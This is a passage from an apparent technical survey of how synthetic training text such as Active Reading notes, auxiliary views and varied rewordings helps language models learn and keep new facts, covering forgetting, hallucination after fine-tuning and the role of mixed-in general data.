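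Recall of the original pages was poor in the runs with a small share of general data and recovered in the longer runs, where that share approached half. When the team asked who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of the weaker models named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. The model had learned what the article was about but mixed up the details, which doesn't look like a general loss of ability. Lin and colleagues leave open why general data would help a model learn new facts, and their runs can't show why, because the share of general data and the length of training increased together.

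For the final model, *WikiExpert*, Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens from 6 million articles, added a trillion tokens of general data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture for four epochs, or 8 trillion tokens in all. They released the model and the synthetic corpus. The table gives the scores they reported in 2025 on SimpleQA, Natural Questions (a test with a more ordinary mix of facts) and TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia websites.

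| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | WikiExpert 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7.3 | 23.5 | 17.1 | 24.9 |
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 31.2 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.5 | 82.7 | 82.9 |

WikiExpert beat a model fifty times its size on obscure facts. On the more common facts in the other two tests, WikiExpert improved by only two to four points and stayed well behind the large models.

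WikiExpert's 23.5% is also far below the 66.3% that the same 8-billion-parameter model reached after studying only the relevant pages. Some SimpleQA questions have no Wikipedia source, which accounts for part of the difference. WikiExpert also had less text about each article, about 170,000 tokens compared with roughly 900,000 for each SimpleWikiQA page. But scores fell when Lin's team added unrelated articles, which suggests that the number of facts a model has to store matters too. The smaller experiment is the better guide for someone with one manual.

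Later work has used synthetic text from the start of training. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on synthetic text. One with 600 million parameters scored 41.7% on a test that checks each statement a model makes about Wikipedia subjects. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which is six times larger, scored 29.5%. The comparison is between whole training recipes, so it can't show which form of synthetic text was responsible for the higher score.

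### Coverage of the answers and overlap between texts

At this scale, differences in how many answers the training texts contain don't explain Active Reading's higher scores. In the check that Lin and colleagues ran on 100 test questions, described earlier, the methods differed little in how many answers their texts covered. Synthetic questions covered the most but scored far below Active Reading.

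They do seem to matter when there is less text per document. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, rewrote about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and trained on 20 billion tokens, or roughly 3,000 per article, whereas Lin's team had hundreds of thousands of words. Two established methods of rewriting web text left out 27% and 23% of a sample of facts from the articles. They usually lost minor people and places, single rows of tables and lists, and exact dates, which they often reduced to a year. A manual contains many such details in its parts lists and tables of settings.

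To fix this, they had a model list the facts first, check each against the page, and then write texts that must include a given fact. These texts covered 85% of the sampled facts. They then changed one feature of the corpus at a time, keeping the number of training tokens the same. PopQA, the test in the last column, has questions about subjects that range from obscure to famous.

| Training text (OLMo-3 7B) | SimpleQA | PopQA |
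|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 23.1% |
| Questions about half of the facts, more per fact | 4.8% | 24.8% |
| Questions about every fact, one per fact | 4.9% | 25.7% |
| Questions about every fact, several per fact | 5.3% | 27.0% |
| Four formats (summaries, rewrites, continuations, questions) | 5.6% | 29.8% |

Covering more facts, asking about each fact in more ways and mixing formats all raised PopQA scores by one to three points. On SimpleQA the differences were half a point or less. Measured coverage and recall rose together, but Wang and colleagues say this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

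With coverage ruled out as the reason for their own result, Lin's team turned to variety, which they measured with self-BLEU. This builds on *BLEU*, a score that compares a text with a set of reference texts. BLEU is the geometric average of the shares of the text's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that also occur in the references, with a penalty for texts that are too short. For example, if the text is "The Ostrand 12 runs on castor oil" and the reference is "The Ostrand 12 press needs castor oil", five of the text's seven words occur in the reference, as do three of its six pairs and one of its five triples. *Self-BLEU* scores each text written from a document against all the others written from the same document, then averages the scores.

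Synthetic questions, like paraphrases, overlapped heavily with one another as measured by self-BLEU, even when there were only a few texts per document. Active Reading texts overlapped less, and those from the task-specific prompt overlapped least. Lin and colleagues concluded that this variety probably explains why Active Reading works better and keeps improving for longer.

### Textbook chapters, blog posts and forum answers

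The experiments described so far increased the amount of varied text along with the number of forms. Lee and colleagues controlled the amount more tightly in their study of *auxiliary views*, their term for texts that explain the same content in another form.

Their 36 source documents are split evenly among computer science papers, US appeals court opinions and medical case reports, and total about 211,000 tokens. All were too recent for the models to have seen, and a search of OLMo-2's pretraining data found no copies. For each document, a model planned and wrote textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions with answers in the style of Stack Exchange. The generated text totals 1.6 million tokens.

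The team then trained models for 100 steps on one of four mixtures: the original documents, the originals with nine paraphrases, those ten versions plus the views, or the views alone. The team added extra copies to the mixtures without views so that every mixture contained the same number of tokens about the documents. In the standard setup that was 41 million tokens, so the originals alone were repeated about 195 times, the originals with paraphrases about 19 times, and the views alone about 25 times. Fewer exact repeats therefore can't explain the views' advantage over paraphrases.

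When the team resumed the original pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model, in the experiment where paraphrases made no practical difference, the views clearly did:

| Training text | Factual, log-probability | Factual, multiple choice | Inference, log-probability | Inference, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Original, paraphrases and views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
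| Views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Explanations unsurprisingly help with inference questions. The gain on factual questions is more surprising, because those questions restate single sentences of the source, and a model trained only on the views never trains on the source. It still beat the model trained repeatedly on the source, although only 33% of the factual answers appear verbatim in the views, compared with 70% in the originals and 60% in a set of 49 paraphrases.

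Lee and colleagues propose that understanding a subject makes its details easier to memorise, as it does for people. Alternatively, the model may have learned enough about the topic to rule out wrong options, which would help with multiple-choice questions but not with open-ended ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured this effect by also testing on events left out of training, but Lee and colleagues report no such control.

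The effect also has limits and exceptions:

- It depends on model size. Views did little for the 1-billion-parameter model, began to help at 7 billion, and helped more up to 32 billion. The larger models might have gained still more at a higher learning rate, since the team used one rate for every size and the advantage grew with the rate.
- It depends on the measure. On factual questions, the views alone win on multiple choice but lose to the repeated source on log-probability, which favours the source's wording.
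- It was not uniform across models or subjects. The team added views to paraphrases for five other models. For OLMo-3 7B, the log-probability of factual answers fell slightly, although its multiple-choice score rose. On factual questions about the medical cases, paraphrases alone did better by log-probability than paraphrases with views.
- The evidence that human-written explanations work too comes from only two documents, for which the team collected real web pages.

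The gains in multiple-choice accuracy are also small. For the five other models, adding views raised factual accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 points and inference accuracy by 0.3 to 5.9. The smallest gain is a single question. The 8.8-point gain in the table is about 28 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance, but that model still got half of the inference questions and more than half of the factual ones wrong. All these gains are far smaller than the jump from 25.7% to 66.3% in the experiment by Lin's team, whose models trained two hundred times as long, mostly on pages already in their pretraining data.

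Background reading also helped, but no more than extra copies of the documents and their paraphrases did. Lee and colleagues tested textbook chapters on the background a reader would need, and the papers and court opinions that the documents cite. Training on the originals and nine paraphrases raised log-probability on factual questions by 4.2. Adding either kind of background reading brought the gain to between 6.7 and 6.9, while filling the same space with extra copies of the originals and paraphrases brought it to 7.3. On inference questions, the three additions helped about equally.

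### How strong the writer model has to be

Lee and colleagues found that neither the writer model's size nor its own score on factual questions predicted how well its views taught facts, though a stronger writer might produce better explanations or add its own knowledge to them. They had eleven writer configurations produce the views, using models from 12 billion to 744 billion parameters, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. Accuracy on the questions ranged from 38.5% to 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for the paraphrases. The best views came from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI that knew the least about the documents, and the worst from one of the 744-billion-parameter configurations. Writers that produced more text tended to produce better results.

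These figures can't tell us much about fine distinctions between writers, since the whole range is two points wide and the views gained at most three points over paraphrases. But Lin and colleagues found the same thing where the gains were large. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3% on SimpleWikiQA after studying notes that an 8-billion-parameter model had written, and 62.3% after studying notes by a 70-billion-parameter model. For a 70-billion-parameter student the order reversed, with 71.5% on the smaller writer's notes and 77.1% on the larger one's. They wonder whether a model learns best from text near its own level, or even from text it wrote itself. (Their table lists the untrained 70-billion-parameter model at 75.8%. That can hardly be a closed-book score, given that the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 17.1% on SimpleQA, so the 70-billion-parameter results are best compared with each other.)

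On the QuALITY articles, scores depended on which model wrote the training text. With 27 million tokens of synthetic questions, Tang and colleagues got 53.0% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote them and 47.5% when gpt-oss-120b did. Their own seven prompts gave 55.5% with GPT-4o and 52.3% with gpt-oss-120b. Yang also got lower scores with EntiGraph text written by Llama than with text written by GPT-4. Short stories and long magazine pieces may be harder to explain than encyclopedia entries, and a weak model may miss the point. GPT-4 may also have known some of the articles already. Lee and colleagues concede that their result might not hold in a highly specialised field where the model writing the text has trouble understanding the source.

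A larger writer model doesn't seem to write more varied text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured self-BLEU in text from small, medium and large models and found no significant difference between them, while human writing was clearly more varied than text from any of the three groups. If variety is what helps the student model learn, this would help explain why the writer's size often doesn't matter.

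### Is variety the cause?

Lin's team compared four kinds of text, and the two with the least overlap gave the best scores. That correlation rests on four cases, and it doesn't explain the largest puzzle in their results. Synthetic questions scored 22 points higher than paraphrases on SimpleWikiQA even though both had high overlap, so a lower self-BLEU wasn't the cause. The questions might have done better because they resemble the test, or because they put a short answer directly after a sentence that names the subject.

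Tang and colleagues measured variety in four ways on five of their passages, and the methods that produced more varied text were not consistently more accurate. Synthetic questions were less varied than paraphrases on every measure but gave higher accuracy. Active Reading was the most varied, or tied for most varied, on all four measures but gave lower accuracy than the seven fixed prompts. The method from *Self-Adapting Language Models*, which trains the writer on its own most successful texts, best fits the theory. Its output was by far the least varied, and its accuracy stopped rising early, at 74.2% with 120 million tokens.

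They also tested how many prompts are worth mixing, with 22 million tokens in every run. Single prompts scored between 79.0% and 85.5%, and all seven together scored 87.7%. The two prompts asking for implications and for critical-thinking questions scored 88.2% together. The half-point difference is about five questions, so the two prompts did about as well as all seven. The same pair did slightly worse than the full set on QuALITY, so the best pair for one corpus may not suit another.

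In Lee's experiment, a model trained on a mixture of textbook chapters, blog posts and forum answers got 39.8% of factual questions right, compared with 39.4% for textbooks alone, 39.8% for forum answers and 38.8% for blogs. On inference questions, textbooks alone did slightly better than the mixture. The mixture led on log-probability, but only by about half a point or less on each kind of question. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on explanations of any kind, not from mixing their forms. An explanation differs from a paraphrase in more than its wording. It connects facts, names what the source calls "it", and may state a conclusion the source leaves to the reader. Lee and colleagues checked how often the words of each test answer appear in the views, but that doesn't show whether a view spells out the inference the question asks for.

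*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) comes closer to a real test because the experimenters set the variety themselves. They wrote new maths problems as variants of existing ones, using between 0.1% and 10% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as seeds. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each set, and the sets their metric rated as more varied tended to produce better models. But a set built from only a few problems also contains less mathematics, so the content changed along with the variety. The experiment also tested problem solving rather than recall of facts.

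To separate the two for factual recall, a trainer could have one model write several hundred texts about each page of the manual from a single prompt, and keep only those that state the oil, the shed and the temperature limit. One student model would then train on the fifty texts that are most alike and another on the fifty that are least alike, for the same number of steps. None of the teams here ran that comparison.

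## Effects on using the new facts and keeping old ones

Most of the experiments so far tested a model soon after it had trained on one set of documents. The owner of the manual will want the model to use the facts as well as state them, keep them when it learns next year's manual, and not start getting other things wrong.

### Stating a fact and using it

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how often a model can state a fact and still fail to use it. They generated invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge, and taught them one at a time to Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. One of the facts is that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Each fact normally got 24 training steps, in one of two ways:

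- Repeated training used the same sentence at every step, in two fixed formats.
- Varied training used 24 different examples. Some reworded the fact or asked and answered a question about it, and others gave a practical consequence or contrasted the fact with the belief it contradicts.

The team then asked five types of question that had not appeared in training, such as these:

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
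|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does zorvathine change state? | It melts below −10 °C. |
| Paraphrase | What happens to zorvathine at −20 °C? | It melts. |
| Application | How would you turn solid zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C. |
| Composition | Could a zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it. |
| Counterfactual | What does cooling do to zorvathine, unlike other metals? | It melts it. |

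A grader model marked every answer twice. Strict marking accepted only the conclusion the question asked for. Lenient marking also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question, such as "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" in reply to the question about the flask. The difference between the two scores is the share of answers in which the model knew the fact but didn't use it properly.

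That gap was 26 to 28 points after repeated training and 3 to 4 points after varied training. Both ranges cover models of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained with LoRA, and the smaller model with all its weights trained.

When the team raised the number of repeated steps from 24 to 192, the model still did well on recall and paraphrase questions but did not consistently improve on the other three types. Some examples in the varied training spell out consequences, which is practice for the application questions. To test whether this explained the advantage of varied training, the team also trained a model only on 24 differently worded requests to recall or restate the fact. That cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so most of the improvement doesn't require worked examples.

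The same model wrote the training examples and the test questions, though in separate requests, so similar phrasing may account for some of the advantage. The composition questions are also easier than the two-hop questions described earlier, because they combine one new fact with one the model had already learned, such as the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues next taught the 4-billion-parameter model twenty facts one at a time, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. At the end they asked about the first 19 facts, using strict marking and leaving out the counterfactual questions. The model got 1% right with repeated training and 46% right with varied training. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

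This is a harsh test because each update trains the model on only one fact. Mixing in general data would probably reduce forgetting with either kind of training.

The team also tried *distillation*, in which a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt acts as a teacher, and the model being trained learns to match the teacher's probabilities without the fact in its own prompt. When the teacher generated the answers in advance, the model got 13% right after twenty facts. When the model generated its own answers during training and the teacher supplied probabilities for them, it got 27% to 31% right, depending on how the team measured the mismatch. Ordinary training with the same varied prompts reached 46%.

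The researchers varied the training of an early fact separately from that of the ten facts that followed it, to find out which facts' wording matters. They did this for 24 early facts, with three runs each. The table gives strict accuracy on the early fact at the end of training.

| Training of the early fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

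Varying the wording of the later facts raised accuracy on the early fact by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 29 to 46). Varying the wording of the early fact itself changed its accuracy by −2.4 points, which could easily be chance. Teaching a fact in many wordings makes it easier to use at first, but doesn't protect it when the model learns new facts. If the owner of the manual teaches next year's edition by repetition, the model could lose this year's facts, even if the owner taught them in many wordings.

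That seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that a model forgets identical copies faster than paraphrases. But the difference was small, and they followed both the copies and the paraphrases with ordinary pretraining data. O'Neill's team found a much larger effect by changing the text that followed.

Repeated training may do more damage because it changes the model more. In these experiments, 24 steps on one sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, and the team did not control for this difference. Lee and colleagues found the opposite with whole documents, where paraphrases moved the weights further than repeats did. Until somebody compares updates of equal size, it's unclear how much of the 45-point difference comes from variety.

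Separating the updates from one another didn't help. Each LoRA update changes the weights along a few directions, and the team added a penalty that pushed each new update away from the directions of earlier ones. The overlap fell by more than half, but accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The overlap was already under 1% before the penalty, so there was little to remove.

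### What is left of a forgotten fact

A model that can't answer any question about a fact may still give a statement of that fact a higher probability than it did before training. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of a plain statement of each fact, on a scale where 0 is the value before training and 1 is the value just after the model learned the fact. With repeated training, the finished model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In the median case, 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained.

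Of the 327 wrong answers the model gave in these cases, 225 contained something from a fact it had learned later. For example, it might answer a question about zorvathine with a fact about another invented substance. This fits a pattern in the research that *InstructReplay* (2026) reviews, where forgetting after fine-tuning is often a change in how the model responds, and the underlying ability remains.

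The evidence for facts about zorvathine is less direct, because the team didn't recover any of the lost answers. Training on later facts might also make any sentence in this style more likely, which could account for some of the remaining log-probability.

Varied training on twenty facts also did some general damage. The model's score on 100 unrelated questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, and its accuracy at applying a brand-new fact given in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. With the twenty learned facts in the prompt, it answered 77% of the application and composition questions correctly, compared with about 46% from memory. So it had lost some ability to reason with facts, but failing to recall them was the bigger problem.

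### Adding more documents

A larger corpus causes a similar problem even when the model learns everything at once. In the Active Reading experiments described earlier, recall of the original Wikipedia pages fell substantially when Lin and colleagues trained on four times as many pages, and fell again with sixteen times as many. Recall recovered in longer runs with a higher learning rate and more general data.

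General ability followed the same course. The model's scores on Natural Questions and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell in the runs with little general data and recovered in the longer ones. Perhaps the high learning rate damaged the model and general data repaired it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the weaker models gave sensible answers with the details mixed up, much as O'Neill's models did.

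Spacing may also have helped, since the longest run spread the same amount of training on the original pages across 32 times as many steps as the shortest.

Even when half the training data was general, the model lost some of its old skills. WikiExpert, which Lin's team trained on notes about all of Wikipedia, scored 48.6% on a test of school mathematics, down from 54.4% for the model they started with, and 39.4% on a coding test, down from 48.0%. It lost less than a point on MMLU. Web text contains relatively little code and worked mathematics, which may be why mixing it in did little to preserve those skills.

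### False statements

Models that mix up facts make confident false statements, and the wording of the training text affects how many. The clearest comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who had their models summarize QuALITY articles from memory. GPT-4 split each summary into claims, checked them against the article, and decided which true claims mattered to the article's main point. The team divided the counts by those for a human-written summary.

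When prompted for longer summaries, the model trained on the original text mostly added false claims. The model trained on EntiGraph text added important true claims and only a few false ones, about as many as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced. In a smaller comparison with the same number of training tokens for each method, it also made consistently fewer false claims than a model trained on paraphrases.

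A longer summary needs more facts, so a model that has learned few of them has to make some up. That would explain false statements about the articles, but not why training on new facts makes a model worse at answering questions about facts it had learned earlier.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that fine-tuning a model on new facts does encourage hallucinations. They sorted questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its rate of wrong answers on other questions rose linearly with the number of unknown facts it learned. Stopping early or leaving out the unknown facts limited the harm, but these remedies are of little use when the goal is to teach those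 facts. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), later controlled studies found the same effect in long answers and in the individual claims within training examples.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models and examined the cause. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other questions it could answer before the training. They also tried training only some parts of the network. *Attention layers* bring in information from earlier tokens, and *feed-forward layers* process each token separately.

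| What the team trained | New facts learned | Known facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training on known facts did no harm, so the damage comes from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. In the full run, accuracy on the left-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the format. It fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, then levelled off. Training only the attention layers avoided the fall because the model learned none of the new facts.

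Kaplan and colleagues kept both kinds of fact by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L_task + λ·L_distill

The training loss is L_task + λL_distill, where L_task is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the second term. L_distill penalises the model for giving different probabilities from those of a frozen copy of itself, saved after one epoch on the known facts. With this penalty, accuracy on the left-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. Penalising changes to the weights instead left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for the penalty on probabilities. LoRA and weight decay were no better.

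### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts did more damage to a model's old ones when the new names resembled real ones, which would be surprising if the model had simply run out of room. They taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million new places, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points when the places had name-like names and by at most 4 when they had codes. With 10,000 places, the loss grew with resemblance to real names: 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for names partly replaced by code, and 10.3 for full names.

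Their explanation is that a model stores facts about similar names in overlapping places. Suppose it learns that Bergadena is in Greece. To a first approximation, the score it gives to Greece as the country of Milan then changes by

η · A · ρ

where η is the learning rate, A depends on the answers involved, and ρ measures how similar the model's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan are. One new fact rarely matters, but thousands of small pushes add up. The more the model's correct answer led the alternatives to begin with, the safer it is. Kaplan and colleagues summarise this in a ratio:

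m / (η·√(S/d))

Here m is the lead of the correct answer, S is the sum of ρ² over all the new facts, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. The smaller the ratio, the more likely the model is to lose the old fact.

The formula predicts the order of the four kinds of name at 10,000 places, but it is less reliable across different numbers of places. The team measured an average similarity to real cities of 0.45 for the codes and 0.71 for the full names. With those values, S is about 40 times larger for a million codes than for 10,000 full names, so the codes should do more damage, but they did less. The team presents the formula as a qualitative account, and the similarity that matters may be much lower for codes than the one they measured.

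If resemblance is the cause, a parts list full of serial numbers should do less harm than a staff directory full of ordinary names.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, traced part of the drop in accuracy on old facts to a change in the model's attention. They used invented people with four attributes each. When they fine-tuned a model on questions about one attribute of people who were not in its earlier training, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people who were. The model paid less attention to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. Forcing the model to keep its original attention pattern reduced the errors on that attribute.

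The errors also spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on a task with the same meaning but different wording.

The wording of the training text may help explain why models confuse facts. In the biography experiments, varied wording made models rely on the name, and repeated wording let them rely on the surrounding words. After repeated training, O'Neill's models answered questions about one invented fact with the content of another, perhaps because they were responding more to the form of the question than to the name in it. This explanation is a guess, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't measure attention, and the experiments by Kaplan's and Dang's teams varied what the model learned, not how many ways the text stated it.

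### Why general data helps

General data does at least two things: it protects what the model knew before, and it sometimes improves learning of the new material. The first is easier to explain. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, who trained small models on invented biographies, a model learns from each token how often different answers go with it. If new text makes up a share α of the training mixture, the model settles towards

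P = (1 − α)·P_old + α·P_new

where P_old and P_new are the answer frequencies in the old and new text. Without old text, α is 1 and the old frequencies drop out entirely. Penalising changes to important weights only slows the model's approach to that point. In their experiments, such a penalty slowed forgetting at first, but the model ended up having forgotten just as much. This agrees with Kaplan's results for penalties on weights, though the analysis assumes a one-layer model.

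The old text has to contain the facts it is meant to protect. Wang and colleagues found that keeping one biography for every person preserved more than keeping two for half of the people. Ordinary web text should therefore protect a model's English and general knowledge much better than it protects facts from last year's manual, so the manual needs to be in the mixture too. Because trainers seldom have the original pretraining data, Wang and colleagues also had the original model write the old text. After training on new people, the model got the first token of an old attribute right 56% of the time when half of the mixture was text the original model had written in response to well-chosen snippets of the new biographies. It got 21% right with an older method that used a generic prompt.

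The second effect appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text. Without any old text, the model scored 22.5% on the non-law subjects of MMLU and 24.4% on the law subjects, no better than guessing. When text written by the original model was mixed in, it scored 40.2% and 30.9%, improving on law even though part of its training text was about other things.

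Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measured this effect on 4 million tokens of new text, about three times the size of Yang's corpus. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text, then compared training on the new text alone with training on a mixture of new text and web text. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for the version without web text. The mixture lowered the held-out loss on the new kind of text. Reaching the same loss without web text would have taken 1.09 times as much code, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.87 times as many instruction-and-answer examples. Mixing general data with 200 million tokens of Basque raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a Basque test by up to 2%.

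Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why mixing general data into training helps. First, training becomes unstable for a few steps when the text changes suddenly, and general data slightly reduces this instability. Second, a model trained on a small sample also fits the sample's accidental features, and general data makes that harder. The second reason matches Lee's finding that larger batches, which held more general data, kept a model trained on repeated text stable. Kotha and Liang also found that general data helped most when pretraining had included little text of the new kind, which is usually true of a private manual. But they measured loss, so their result is indirect evidence about recall.

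General data also makes a higher learning rate safe. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), tiny models learned English and then Spanish. A high learning rate in the Spanish stage made them forget more English. When the batches still included some English, the models learned Spanish much faster at the high rate without the extra forgetting. Lin's team raised the learning rate and the share of general data together, so this effect may be part of what restored their model's recall of Wikipedia.

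Lin and colleagues propose two other explanations. General data may restore some of the model's ability to answer questions, or its variety may keep the model able to learn new facts. An experiment by Dang's team supports the first explanation. They trained a model on unknown facts, then on a small amount of known material. When the known material made up 20% of the total, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and attention to names recovered. Mixing the same material in throughout worked less well. Errors also fell for attributes that the known material didn't cover, so the material did more than restore recall of particular facts.

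Mixing in general data doesn't reliably protect every ability from forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compared models trained on legal material with and without general data. Forgetting fell for some abilities and rose for others, particularly willingness to do a task and keeping to a required format, and the results also varied with the model and training method. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models that saw specialised text early in pretraining kept an advantage over models that saw it only later, however much general data the trainers mixed in at that stage.
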